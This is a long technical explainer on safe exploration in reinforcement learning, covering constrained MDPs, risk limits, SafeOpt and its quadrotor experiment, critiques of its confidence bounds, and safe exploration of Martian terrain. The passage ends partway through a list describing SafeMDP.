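# Safe exploration: how a reinforcement learner collects its own data under a limit on risk

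## Learning by trial under a limit on harm

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting and observing the results. After each action it receives a number that scores the outcome, and it adjusts its later choices to raise the total score. Safe exploration deals with the harm the program can do while it learns. The program has to try some actions before it knows their effects, and a single trial on a real machine or patient can do irreversible damage. Safe exploration methods let the program gather experience while keeping its behaviour within a stated limit on risk, usually with few trials available.

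The *state* is what the learner knows about its situation at a given moment, and an *action* is one of the choices open to it there. The *reward* is the score that follows an action. The *policy* is the rule the learner uses to choose an action in each state, and learning means changing that rule. An *episode* is one run in the environment, from a start state to an end or a reset. The *interaction budget* is the number of steps, episodes or trials the learner may use.

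Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008) built a simulated gas turbine for *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*. Its state consists of the fuel supply, between 0 and 1, and the strength of humming, a vibration in the combustion chamber. The controller's three actions are to raise the fuel by 0.05, lower it by 0.05 or leave it unchanged. The reward grows with the fuel, because more fuel means more power, and drops when the humming becomes heavy enough to damage the turbine.

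A controller that has never run the turbine has no data on how much fuel is too much. Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* describes the resulting dilemma in its introduction. To earn a lot of reward, a learner must prefer actions that have worked before, but to find such actions it must try ones it has never selected. Where outcomes vary by chance, it must try each of them many times. A program that learns from a fixed dataset, such as a log of past turbine runs, avoids this dilemma because it doesn't run the turbine while it learns. However, it can learn only what the log covers, and someone had to run the turbine to produce the log.

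### How learners explore

The simplest way to explore is at random. Under the ε-greedy rule, the learner usually takes the action that looks best so far but, with a small probability ε, picks an action at random. Random exploration is slow when the reward comes at the end of a long chain of choices. If a task requires ten correct choices in a row between two options, a learner choosing at random completes it on average once in 1,024 episodes. To direct the search, the designer can add an exploration bonus to the reward for states or actions the learner has seldom tried. The bonus shrinks as the learner revisits them.

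An optimistic learner explores by choosing as if every uncertain reward were as high as the data allow. For each action it keeps a *confidence bound*, an upper or lower limit on an unknown quantity that holds with a stated probability, given the data. Suppose action A has an estimated reward of 5, give or take 1, and action B an estimated reward of 4, give or take 3. A learner that goes by the estimates alone picks A, but an optimistic learner compares the upper bounds, 6 and 7, and picks B. Either B turns out well, or the trial lowers its upper bound. A cruder version starts every estimate at a high value. *Exploration and Exploitation*, a section of a 2023 textbook on artificial intelligence, warns that such a learner can go on treating some actions as good for a long time with no real evidence for them.

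García and Fernández (2015) observe in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* that most exploration methods do not account for the risk of actions, and that ε-greedy exploration may crash a helicopter repeatedly. Low reward teaches the learner to avoid crashing only after it has crashed.

In the turbine example, failure can become unavoidable while the reward is still high. Hans and colleagues call a step fatal if its reward falls below −1. At nine-tenths of full fuel and a humming level of 1, the reward is about 3.2. But in their equations, each step multiplies the humming by twice the fuel level, and the controller can cut the fuel by only 0.05 at a time. Even if it starts cutting at once, the humming grows almost ninefold within six steps and the reward drops below −1. A learner that judges safety by its latest reward will enter such states, and random exploration will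 reach them sooner or later.

The term "safe exploration" goes back at least to a 2008 paper by Hans and colleagues at Siemens, who wanted to use learning controllers on industrial plants. Researchers had studied risk in reinforcement learning since the 1990s, mostly by changing the learner's goal, for instance from the best average outcome to the best worst case. Hans and colleagues objected that such methods either assumed a known environment or tolerated harmful states during exploration. The only precedent they recognised for exploration in safety-critical settings was apprenticeship learning, in which the learner starts from a teacher's demonstrations. By 2015 the literature was large enough for García and Fernández to treat changes to the exploration process as one of the two main branches of safe reinforcement learning, alongside changes to the goal.

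The usual counterpart to optimism about reward is *pessimism* about cost. The learner treats each uncertain cost as if it were as high as the data allow, and it avoids an action until the upper bound on its cost falls below the limit. If the limit is 1 and the estimated cost of action B is 0.5, give or take 1, then B is forbidden because its cost may be as high as 1.5. This creates a deadlock, because the direct way to narrow the bound on B is to try B, which the rule forbids. The learner has to get information about B from similar actions it has already tried or from people who knew something about B beforehand.

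### Writing the limit down

Most research on the subject states the problem as a *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP), a framework that Eitan Altman set out in 1999. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on the history before them. In a CMDP each step produces two numbers. One is the reward, and the other is a *cost*, which records harm or risk separately. Let J(π) stand for the expected total reward of an episode under policy π, and C(π) for its expected total cost. The problem is then:

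maximise J(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ d

Here d is the risk limit. The fuller version in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) allows several costs, each with its own limit, and gives less weight to later steps. García and Fernández count the need to choose d among the weak points of the approach, because a badly chosen limit is either too permissive or too restrictive.

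An obvious shortcut is to subtract the cost from the reward and let an ordinary learner maximise the difference. The trouble lies in the weight: too small a penalty leaves the limit broken, and too large a one makes the learner needlessly timid. A *Lagrange multiplier* is a penalty weight that adjusts itself. The learner maximises reward minus λ times cost, where λ acts as a price on harm, and after each round it updates the price:

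λ ← λ + α (C(π) − d), with λ never below zero

The penalty on harm rises when the policy causes more harm than the limit allows and falls when it causes less. The number α sets the size of each adjustment.

Suppose, for illustration, that the turbine controller can run hard, for a reward of 10 and a cost of 4 per episode, or gently, for a reward of 6 and no cost, and that the limit on expected cost is 1. If each unit of cost carries a penalty of λ, running hard is worth 10 − 4λ and running gently is worth 6. When λ is below 1, the controller runs hard and breaks the limit. When λ is above 1, it runs gently and gives up reward that the limit would have allowed. When λ is exactly 1, the two options tie, and the best policy within the limit runs hard with probability 1/4 in each episode, for an expected reward of 7 and an expected cost of 1. This is an example of Altman's result that the best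 policy in a CMDP may have to randomise.

The example also shows why a Lagrange multiplier offers little protection during learning. A controller that starts with λ at zero runs hard at first, and λ rises to the right value only because the cost exceeds the limit.

### Four kinds of limit

The best policy in the turbine example keeps to the limit and still does four units of damage in a quarter of its episodes. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the limit is meant to prevent. The most common limit is on expected total cost. Others are on the probability of harm, the cost of each step, or the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which is the average outcome in a given share of the worst cases, such as the worst 5%.

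| Limit on | Condition | What it permits that another limit would forbid |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | The average total cost per episode is at most d | A very costly episode, if enough cheap ones offset it |
| Probability of harm | The chance of any harm in an episode is at most δ | Harm of any size, in a small enough share of episodes |
| Every single step | The cost is at most d at each step, without exception | Small costs at every step that add up to a large total |
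| Worst share of outcomes | The average total cost of the worst 5% of episodes is at most d | Mild harm in every episode |

A policy that does no harm in 99 episodes out of 100 and incurs a cost of 100 in the remaining one has an expected cost of 1, so it meets a limit of 1 on expected cost. Its worst 5% of episodes have an average cost of 20, so it fails the same limit on CVaR. The average cost of the worst episodes is always at least as high as the average over all episodes, so a policy that meets a CVaR limit also meets the same limit on expected cost. A limit on the probability of harm may rule out mild but frequent harm that a CVaR limit allows.

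Engineers choose among these limits based on the damage they want to prevent. Kushwaha and colleagues give a robot's joint torque as a typical case for a limit on every step, because too much torque even once can ruin the hardware. A spacecraft landing calls for a limit on the probability of a crash, and a financial portfolio calls for a limit on CVaR.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) shows how one formulation can stand in for another. If the cost is 1 for every step in a dangerous state and 0 elsewhere, the expected total cost is the expected number of dangerous steps, and the probability of at least one such step cannot exceed that number. An ordinary CMDP with a limit of 0.01 therefore also keeps the probability of harm at or below 1%. This substitution can be far too cautious. A robot that enters the danger zone in one episode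 out of 1,000 and stays there for 50 steps has an expected cost of 0.05, which exceeds the limit, although its chance of harm is only 0.1%.

A second conversion turns a limit on the total cost into a limit on each step. The learner starts with an allowance of d, subtracts the cost of each step, and may take only steps whose cost fits within what is left. This keeps the total within d in every episode, whereas the standard CMDP does so only on average. Wachi and colleagues regard step-by-step limits as easier to handle in both theory and practice, but note that guaranteeing the limit in every episode usually lowers the reward.

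### Harm during learning and harm afterwards

All of these conditions apply to a policy, but a learner uses many policies before it settles on one. The limit can apply to every policy the learner uses while collecting data, or only to the final one. This decision matters more than the choice of formula. A limit on the final policy is enough if the learning takes place in a simulator, where crashes waste only computing time. A controller that learns on a working turbine needs the limit from the first episode.

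Guarantees that hold during training are more common for limits on every step than for limits on expected total cost. Wachi and colleagues list 17 works on learners that collect their own data under a limit on expected total cost, and only one has such a guarantee. Of the eight they list for limits on every step with a fixed threshold, seven do. This is partly because researchers working on step-by-step limits often had planetary rovers or medical treatment in mind.

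Three measures describe how well the learning went. *Regret* is the total reward lost during learning compared with π⋆, the best policy that respects the limit. It is the sum over all episodes of J(π⋆) − J(πₖ), where πₖ is the policy used in episode k. *Simple regret* is the shortfall of the final policy alone. *Constraint violation* is the total amount by which the policies used during learning exceed the limit. Each episode adds C(πₖ) − d if that is positive, and zero otherwise.

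Regret can mislead when a paper reports it without the violation. Suppose the turbine controller learns for 100 episodes, running hard in the first 20 and gently in the other 80. The best policy within the limit earns 7 per episode. Each hard episode earns 10, which lowers the regret by 3, while each gentle one adds 1. The total regret is 20, or 0.2 per episode, which looks like efficient learning. But the violation is 60, because each of the first 20 episodes exceeded the limit by 3. Some papers let cautious episodes cancel harmful ones in this sum, which would put the learner 20 points under the limit even though later caution cannot undo a breakdown in the tenth episode.

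Simple regret is the natural measure when only the final policy matters. If the controller delivers the gentle policy after its 100 episodes, its simple regret is 1 and that policy does no harm, but neither figure includes the 20 damaging episodes.

### What a small budget can show

A learner on real equipment can seldom run many trials. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, that trials take time, energy and equipment, and often require a person to supervise or reset the machine. A failure may also leave the robot unable to continue. Statistically, a few hundred trials can prove little about safety.

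Suppose an engineer wants to show, with 95% confidence, that a drone manoeuvre crashes in at most 1% of trials. If the true crash rate were 1%, the probability of n independent trials without a crash would be 0.99 to the power n. The engineer needs this probability to be below 0.05, so that a manoeuvre with a crash rate of 1% or more would rarely get through every trial without a crash by luck. The probability is just over 0.05 for 298 trials and 0.0495 for 299, so the engineer needs 299 trials without a crash. Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3* gives the same number for pass-fail tests of manufactured goods.

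Two hundred trials are too few to show with 95% confidence that a manoeuvre crashes in at most 1% of flights. A manoeuvre that crashes at exactly that rate has a 13% chance of completing 200 trials without a crash, so a clean record shows only that the crash rate is below about 1.5%. Meeting the 1% target takes 299 trials with no crashes, or 473 with one. Collins (2010), in *Binomial Distribution*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, does the same calculation for a failure rate of at most 10%, which takes 29 trials with no failures or 46 with one.

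Stricter limits on harm quickly become impractical to verify. Drug-safety researchers use the rule of three. As *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains, after n cases with no harm, the upper 95% confidence limit on the risk is about 3/n. Showing that harm occurs at most once in 10,000 trials would therefore take about 30,000 trials without harm.

These numbers are too optimistic for a learner, because they assume the same manoeuvre under the same conditions every time, while a learner keeps changing its policy. If it spreads 200 trials evenly over ten versions, each version gets 20, and 20 clean trials rule out only crash rates above about 14%. The trials also carry the risk they measure. A manoeuvre with a 1% crash rate will crash about three times, on average, in 299 flights.

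When the limit on harm is strict, most of the assurance of safety has to come from knowledge that the learner did not get from its own trials. García and Fernández reach the same conclusion by a different argument. They point out that a learner without outside knowledge must visit a harmful state before it can label the state as harmful.

Such knowledge can replace many trials. Suppose that each flight also measures the drone's clearance from the nearest wall, and that the engineer has good reason to think the clearances follow a bell curve. If 20 flights show an average clearance of 50 centimetres with a standard deviation of 10, a collision is five standard deviations from the average, and those flights are enough to establish a crash rate below 1% at 95% confidence. This guarantee depends heavily on the bell curve assumption. If gusts occasionally throw the drone half a metre sideways,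 the assumption is wrong and the guarantee no longer holds.

The most common assumption is smoothness, meaning that similar settings produce similar results, so a trial at one setting also gives information about its neighbours. This lets a pessimistic learner, which would otherwise keep avoiding untried actions, narrow its bound on an untried action by trying one close to it. The learner still needs somewhere to begin, so most methods also require a safe starting point, which is at least one setting or state that people know to be harmless.

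A safe baseline policy is a complete policy that respects the limit from the outset, though it usually earns low reward. In many plants, the existing controller already serves as one. In a simulated turbine, Hans and colleagues used a simple controller as a backup that took over whenever the learner reached an unknown state. The controller raised the fuel when the fuel was at or below 0.4 and otherwise lowered it. With this backup, the learner explored large parts of the turbine's states without a fatal step, and the data yielded a policy that matched the best possible one.

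Where people understand a danger, they can supply a model of it, such as the equations of motion for a braking car, and a safety filter can use the model to reject an action before it takes effect. The remaining option is a supervisor, either a person or a second program, who gives advice or takes over. The difficulty is timing. García and Fernández describe learners that ask for help once the current state is too unlike any they remember, and point out that by then it may be too late. In their later work, the learner becomes gradually more likely to follow the supervisor's advice as it moves away from familiar states.

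## Tuning a flying quadrotor without a crash

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, used a smoothness assumption and one safe starting point to improve a drone's controller in flight. The drone was a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small quadrotor (a helicopter with four rotors). They tuned its movement along one horizontal axis and left the other directions to separate controllers. A simple rule set the drone's tilt:

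tilt = k₁ × (position − target) + k₂ × velocity

The task was to find good values for the two gains, k₁ and k₂. The researchers had no accurate model of the drone from which to calculate them, because the tilt command went to the manufacturer's on-board controller, whose workings they did not know. They therefore had to find the gains by flying. They started with both gains at −0.4, which kept the drone stable but made it respond poorly. The method could choose among 10,000 combinations of values between −0.6 and 0.1, some of which would certainly have crashed the drone.

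In each trial the drone had five seconds to move one metre. It lost points for distance from the target, for unnecessary motion and for control effort. The researchers did not define safety as the absence of a crash. A setting counted as unsafe if its score fell below a threshold tied to the starting controller's score, on the reasoning that an unstable drone scores far worse within five seconds. The threshold had to lie somewhat below the starting score, because otherwise the method could not have shown any neighbouring setting to be safe. (The printed formula, which uses 95% of the starting controller's cost, appears to contain a sign error: taken literally, it makes the starting controller itself unsafe.)

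The run took 30 trials, or two and a half minutes of scored flight. The final controller moved the drone to its target quickly and smoothly, and no setting tested during the run scored below the threshold. Berkenkamp and colleagues show the improvement as flight paths and give no percentage.

They used a form of *Bayesian optimisation*, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next trial, aiming to find the best setting in few trials. The ordinary form does not account for safety. According to Berkenkamp and colleagues, it would have begun with both gains at 0.1, where the model was least certain and the drone was unstable. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026), a review that covers 110 hardware studies, credits the quadrotor experiment with introducing safe Bayesian optimisation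 to robotics and control.

Even if all 30 trials had used the same setting, they would rule out only failure rates above about 9.5%, so the case for safety depends on the method and its assumptions.

### How SafeOpt chooses the next trial

The method was a modified version of SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui, Alkis Gotovos, Joel Burdick and Andreas Krause had introduced the same year. SafeOpt picks settings to try from a list of candidates. Let f(a) be the performance of setting a, averaged over random disturbances, and let h be the safety threshold. Each trial gives the learner a noisy measurement of f at one setting.

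It first tests the safe starting point and fits a *Gaussian process* to the result. This is a statistical model that predicts an unknown function, with an uncertainty at every point. Its main component is the *kernel*, a function k(a, a′) that specifies how closely the performance of two settings is related. In the quadrotor experiment, two settings have a correlation of 0.95 if they differ by 0.01 in one gain, 0.48 if they differ by 0.05, and 0.14 if they differ by 0.1.

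Given past results y, the model's prediction for setting a and the variance of that prediction are:

μ(a) = k(a)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(a) = k(a, a) − k(a)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k(a)

Here K contains the kernel values between all pairs of past trials, and k(a) contains those between a and each past trial. The variance of the measurement noise is s², and I is the identity matrix. In effect, the prediction is a weighted sum of past results, and the uncertainty σ(a) is small near past trials and grows with distance from them. The learner then computes a lower and an upper confidence bound:

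l(a) = μ(a) − β σ(a)

u(a) = μ(a) + β σ(a)

A larger β gives wider, more cautious bounds. Berkenkamp and colleagues use β = 2, and in their version a setting is in the safe set if l(a) ≥ h.

Suppose the threshold is 0 and the model initially predicts 0 everywhere with a standard deviation of 1. The first trial gives a result of 2 with negligible noise. With the quadrotor's kernel, a setting 0.01 away then has a prediction of 1.90 and a lower bound of 1.29, so it is safe to try. A setting 0.05 away has a prediction of 0.97 but a lower bound of −0.78, so the learner cannot try it yet.

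The original SafeOpt extends the safe set by means of a *Lipschitz constant* L, which is the most that performance can change when the setting changes by one unit. If a is in the safe set and d(a, a′) is its distance from a′, then a′ is safe as well when:

l(a) − L × d(a, a′) ≥ h

For example, suppose a tested setting performs at least 0.6 above the threshold and L is 2. Performance can drop by at most 0.6 over a distance of 0.3, so every setting within 0.3 of the tested one is safe.

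The learner does not spend trials on every safe setting. It considers a safe setting only if a trial there could pay off in one of two ways. The setting might be the best one, which is possible if its upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound in the safe set:

u(a) ≥ the largest l(a′) in the safe set

Or a trial there might enlarge the safe set, which is possible if a result as good as the upper bound would make some new setting safe:

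u(a) − L × d(a, a′) ≥ h for some a′ outside the safe set

The quadrotor version does not use L. It adds an imaginary result equal to u(a) to the data, refits the model and checks whether any new setting becomes safe. Of the settings that pass either test, the learner tries the one with the widest gap between its bounds, u(a) − l(a).

In the example, suppose the tested setting is 1.0, so the safe set runs from 0.7 to 1.3. At 1.3 the guaranteed margin above the threshold is zero, but suppose the upper bound on the margin is 1.2. Setting 1.3 might be the best, because its margin could be as high as 1.2, compared with the 0.6 guaranteed at 1.0. Trying it might also enlarge the safe set, because a margin of 1.2 would make everything up to 1.9 safe. The learner tries 1.3 if no other candidate has a wider gap between its upper and lower bounds. If the trial raises the lower bound at 1.3 to 0.8,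 the safe set extends up to 1.7.

The learner thus uses pessimistic estimates to decide which settings it may try and optimistic estimates to judge what it could gain from them. On the quadrotor, the first few trials stayed close to the starting gains. Later trials spread out to enlarge the safe set, and the last ones clustered around the best gains. At the end, the method recommends the setting with the highest lower bound.

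Later versions handle several safety limits at once, with a model for each. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes such a version for communication networks, where performance is the quality of the received signal.

### What the guarantee covers

A proof shows that if β is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting in the safe set is safe in every round (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2024, *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*). With δ at 0.01, the chance of choosing even one unsafe setting during the whole run is at most 1%. The proof covers only average performance, so a strong gust can still spoil a trial at a safe setting.

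SafeOpt looks only for the best setting it can reach from the start by safe steps. Suppose that in the example all settings between 2.0 and 2.2 perform well below the threshold. The learner cannot cross that gap, so it will never find the best setting if that is 3.0. Bottero and colleagues point out that finding the best setting overall is in general impossible without trying unsafe ones. *GoSafe* (2021) uses a backup controller to extend SafeOpt towards that goal. SafeOpt also assumes that the learner can jump from any setting to any other between trials, but a rover has to drive to each new place.

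Computation also limits SafeOpt, because it checks every setting on a grid that grows quickly with the number of gains. At 100 values per gain, two gains make 10,000 combinations and six make a trillion. The search for settings that might enlarge the safe set is especially slow, because the computer has to refit the model for each candidate. Berkenkamp and colleagues shortened this search by checking the most uncertain candidates first and stopping at the first that passed.

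*Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation* (Zagorowska, König and colleagues, 2023) replaced the grid with a series of optimisation problems. On an industrial positioning machine, this needed a seventh of the computation of an exhaustive search.

### Rules of thumb in place of the proof

The most serious criticism concerns β. A standard form of the proof requires:

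β = B + R √(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

R reflects the size of the measurement noise, γ measures how much the trials so far could have revealed about f, and B is an upper bound on the smoothness norm of f. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) found in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that every implementation they knew of set β by a rule of thumb instead of computing it from these quantities. The quadrotor team fixed β at 2 and others chose 3 or 4, but the proof does not hold for a fixed β.

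The full name of the smoothness norm is the norm in a *reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (RKHS). Roughly, this space consists of all the functions that one can build by adding up bumps in the shape of the kernel, and the norm measures how much bump a function needs. For bumps with heights α₁, α₂ and so on, centred at a₁, a₂ and so on, it is:

norm² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(aᵢ, aⱼ)

*Principled Design of Expected Improvement for Continuous Simulation Optimization* (2026) explains that a function with a smaller norm is smoother or fits the kernel better. If the kernel is scaled so that k(a, a) = 1, one bump of height 1 has a norm of 1. The sum of a hundred such bumps, too far apart to overlap, has a norm of 10, although it is no taller or steeper than one bump.

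The norm is hard to guess because it depends on the whole function, including the parts that nobody has tried. An engineer may have a fair idea of how high performance can go or how fast it changes, but that isn't enough to determine the norm. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that turns ordinary engineering knowledge into a usable number. SafeOpt-type methods still assume one. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) requires the norm itself, and *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (2025) requires an upper bound on it.

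To test the effect of setting β to 2, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10. For such functions the proof requires a β of more than 10, so the valid bounds are over five times as wide as those with a β of 2. In a first test, they drew 10,000 sets of noisy measurements from each function and computed the bounds with a β of 2. On average, the true function went outside the bounds in 2,727 of the 10,000 cases, but the number varied enormously between functions.

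They then ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on each function. "Performance reached" is the share of the distance from the threshold to the best possible value that SafeOpt covered.

| Choice of β | Runs that never got started | Runs with an unsafe trial, all functions | Runs with an unsafe trial, worst function | Performance reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
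| From the formula, norm assumed to be 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| From the formula, true norm of 10 | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| From the formula, norm assumed to be 20 | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |

The formula works when the assumed norm is correct. When it was a quarter of the true norm, the average failure rate stayed below the permitted 1%. But the guarantee is supposed to hold for each function separately, and on the worst function it failed in 1,338 of 10,000 runs. Guessing too high also causes trouble, because at twice the true norm the bounds were so wide that two-thirds of the runs never got started.

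The kernel can also be wrong. In another test, Fiedler and colleagues used the correct norm but a kernel that correlated settings over four times the true distance, and unsafe trials occurred again.

These were artificial functions, and the 28.6% comes from the worst of a hundred. The quadrotor team had also chosen a cautious kernel, whose correlations fade over a small part of the range. Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge that SafeOpt has worked well on real machines, but they conclude that SafeOpt as people use it is a cautious search without a hard guarantee. An engineer who looked for a value of β that causes no failures would have to risk failures during the search.

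### Replacing the norm or estimating it

Fiedler and colleagues proposed an alternative called Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, or LoSBO. It takes the safety decision away from the Gaussian process. The user supplies the Lipschitz constant L and a bound E on the measurement noise. After a trial at setting a with result y, every setting a′ that meets this condition joins the safe set:

y − E − L × d(a, a′) ≥ h

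If the drone measures a margin of 0.7 above the threshold and the noise is never more than 0.1, the true margin is at least 0.6. With L = 2, every setting within a distance of 0.3 is also safe, because the true performance at a is at least y − E and can drop by at most L × d(a, a′) between a and a′. Safety is certain as long as L and E are correct. The Gaussian process now only chooses among safe settings, so a bad kernel or β can waste trials without making them unsafe.

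In the same tests, LoSBO had no unsafe trials, almost never failed to start and reached 90.9% of the possible performance. Both LoSBO and SafeOpt were given a Lipschitz constant that Fiedler and colleagues had calculated from the true function, plus a 10% margin, which no one tuning a real machine could do. Unlike SafeOpt, LoSBO has no proof that it will eventually find the best reachable setting. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it explores badly in some cases, though they encountered none.

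In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) suggest that L can come from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation, and leave it to engineers to judge case by case. The learner cannot safely estimate L from its own trials, because those trials have to be safe before it knows L.

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, object that the Lipschitz constant L and the noise bound are usually unknown too, and that estimating L is about as hard as estimating the norm. In their example of how abruptly performance can change, a system that multiplies its error by 0.9999 at each step settles down, while the error of one that multiplies it by 1.0001 grows exponentially. L is very large for a controller near such a boundary. If L is 200 instead of 2, a margin of 0.6 guarantees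 safety only for settings within 0.003, so the learner barely moves.

Tokmak and colleagues keep the norm and estimate it from the trials. In each round, their method generates 1,000 random functions that fit the results so far, up to noise, and whose norms it can calculate. It discards a limited number of the largest norms as outliers and uses the largest remaining norm as its estimate. A neural network provides a second estimate, which can raise the first but not lower it. As trials accumulate, the random functions become more alike and the estimate becomes tighter.

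The method also estimates separate norms for small regions around past trials. A single norm for the whole range would make the learner needlessly conservative, because performance tends to drop most steeply in unsafe regions that it never enters.

In a test on 200 artificial functions, the estimate fell below the true norm twice. The method improved controllers in six simulated tasks without an unsafe trial, while SafeOpt, when given too low a norm, crashed a simulated lunar lander. The method also tuned two controller values on a real pendulum, kept upright by a motorised arm, in 30 rounds without an unsafe trial.

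The guarantee is weaker than SafeOpt's. With the values used in these experiments, the estimate is high enough with probability 90% and the confidence bounds hold with probability 99%, so the probability that a run has no unsafe trial is about 89%. There is also a 1% risk that the 90% figure is wrong because the random functions were unrepresentative.

It also depends on the assumption that the norm of the real performance function comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of the random ones. Tokmak and colleagues admit that this amounts to a prior belief about an unknown function. The 200 test functions do little to check the assumption, because they were also random sums of kernel bumps. An earlier paper, *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024), assumed instead that the random functions' average norm was at least as high as the real function's norm. It proved that the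 norm estimate was reliable, but not that the resulting trials were safe.

Some such assumption is unavoidable. A finite set of measurements can only give a lower bound on the norm, because the function may always have another bump between two trials. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, write that there is still no general way to estimate the norm. Their method samples a function ever more densely, tracks how the norm of the smoothest curve through the samples levels off, and extrapolates to the final value. It requires a sufficiently smooth function and noise-free measurements that are safe to take anywhere. It therefore suits a function that a computer can evaluate offline, but not a drone in flight, where measurements are noisy and some trials are unsafe.

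## Exploring Martian terrain without getting stuck

Unlike a drone tuned with SafeOpt, a planetary rover has to drive to every place it examines, and it can get stuck there. The floor of a crater may be flat and harmless, for example, but once the rover has driven down, every slope may be too steep for it to climb back out.

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, based their definition of safety on this problem. An environment is *ergodic* if the learner can get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy, so that it can eventually undo every mistake. Most exploration methods assume ergodicity, and their guarantees of efficient learning fail without it. Few physical systems are ergodic. A crashed helicopter, for example, can't return to the air on its own.

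### Policies that can get home

Requiring a certain return would rule out almost everything, since some unlucky series of events can break nearly any machine. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore let the user choose a probability p, the safety level. The rover starts at a home state and follows an exploration policy until a recall signal arrives at a random time T. It then switches to a return policy. The exploration policy is safe at level p if some return policy satisfies:

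average over possible maps of P(the rover gets home from its state at time T) ≥ p

The average covers all maps that fit what the rover has seen, weighted by their probability. The rover doesn't know which map is real, so it has to use one return policy for all of them. Suppose a valley has two exits, one of which ends in a pit, and the rover cannot tell them apart. A way home certainly exists, but the rover has only an even chance of choosing it.

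This definition applies to policies, and Moldovan and Abbeel show with a counterexample that a list of safe states could not replace it. Two policies in their example pass through the same state. One keeps at least an 80% chance of getting home, while the other repeats a risky action there until it ends up in a state with no exit. Similarly, if each crossing of a ledge carries a 2% risk of a fall, a rover that crosses 100 times has an 87% chance of falling. The risk depends on how often the policy crosses the ledge, so the ledge can't be classified as safe or unsafe on its own.

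Moldovan and Abbeel also proved that deciding whether a policy with the required chance of return exists is *NP-hard*, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a method that stays fast as the problems grow. The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a map. The puzzle is to find out whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause has three alternatives, such as "X or Y or not Z". On the map, each clause becomes a stage of the route home with three crossings, one for each alternative, and a crossing is open only if its alternative is true. A rover that hasn't been given the values has some chance of getting home exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast test for safe return would also be a fast way to solve 3SAT.

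Their way round this is a stricter condition that a computer can check. It replaces the many possible maps with a single average map and charges a penalty for uncertainty. If P(s′) is the unknown probability that an action leads to state s′, and P̄(s′) is its average over the possible maps, the penalty for the action is the size of:

σ = Σ over s′ of E[min(0, P(s′) − P̄(s′))]

Suppose the only way out of a hollow is a ramp that the rover can climb on 80% of the possible maps and can never climb on the rest. The true chance of return is 0.8. On the average map, however, every attempt succeeds with probability 0.8, so a rover that keeps trying always gets out. The penalty corrects this error by subtracting 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 per attempt. The expected number of attempts on the average map is 1.25, so the total penalty is 0.4 and the calculated chance of return is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Because the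 calculated chance is never higher than the true one, a policy that passes the stricter test is safe. But the test also rejects some safe policies, because it can overestimate the risk. In this example it gives a risk of failure of 0.4, twice the true risk.

The rover first finds the best return policy on the average map, which gives a lower bound on its chance of getting home from each state. It then solves a constrained Markov decision process, maximising its exploration bonus while keeping the chance of return, after penalties, at or above p. It repeats both steps after every move.

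Moldovan and Abbeel tested the method on elevation data for a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, divided into 20-metre squares. The simulated rover could climb slopes of up to 5 degrees, descend slopes of up to 45 degrees and measure the height of distant ground. Each run lasted 15,000 moves. The second column shows how far the entropy of the rover's height map, a measure of its uncertainty, fell during the run.

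| Required chance of return | Fall in uncertainty about the terrain | Planning time per move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| None | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

The rover with no return requirement learned least, because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that had to meet the 0.98 level on the average map, without the penalty, did just as badly. The figure at 0.70 is high, but that level allows a 30% chance that the rover can't return.

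### How SafeMDP decides where to drive

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) extended SafeOpt to a learner that has to travel. Its method, SafeMDP, assumes that the rover knows exactly where each move leads and is uncertain only about which places or moves are safe. This assumption avoids the NP-hard problem, because a safe route stays safe every time the rover takes it. Finding a way back is then an ordinary route search, and safety can be treated as a property of individual states after all.

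As in SafeOpt, a Gaussian process gives each state a lower and an upper bound on its safety value, which must not fall below a threshold. A new state has to meet three conditions before the rover may visit it:

- **Safe.** The new state passes SafeOpt's Lipschitz test: it is close enough to a state the rover may already visit, and the lower bound there is high enough, that its own value cannot be below the threshold.
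- **Reachable.** One move leads to the new state from a state the rover may already visit.
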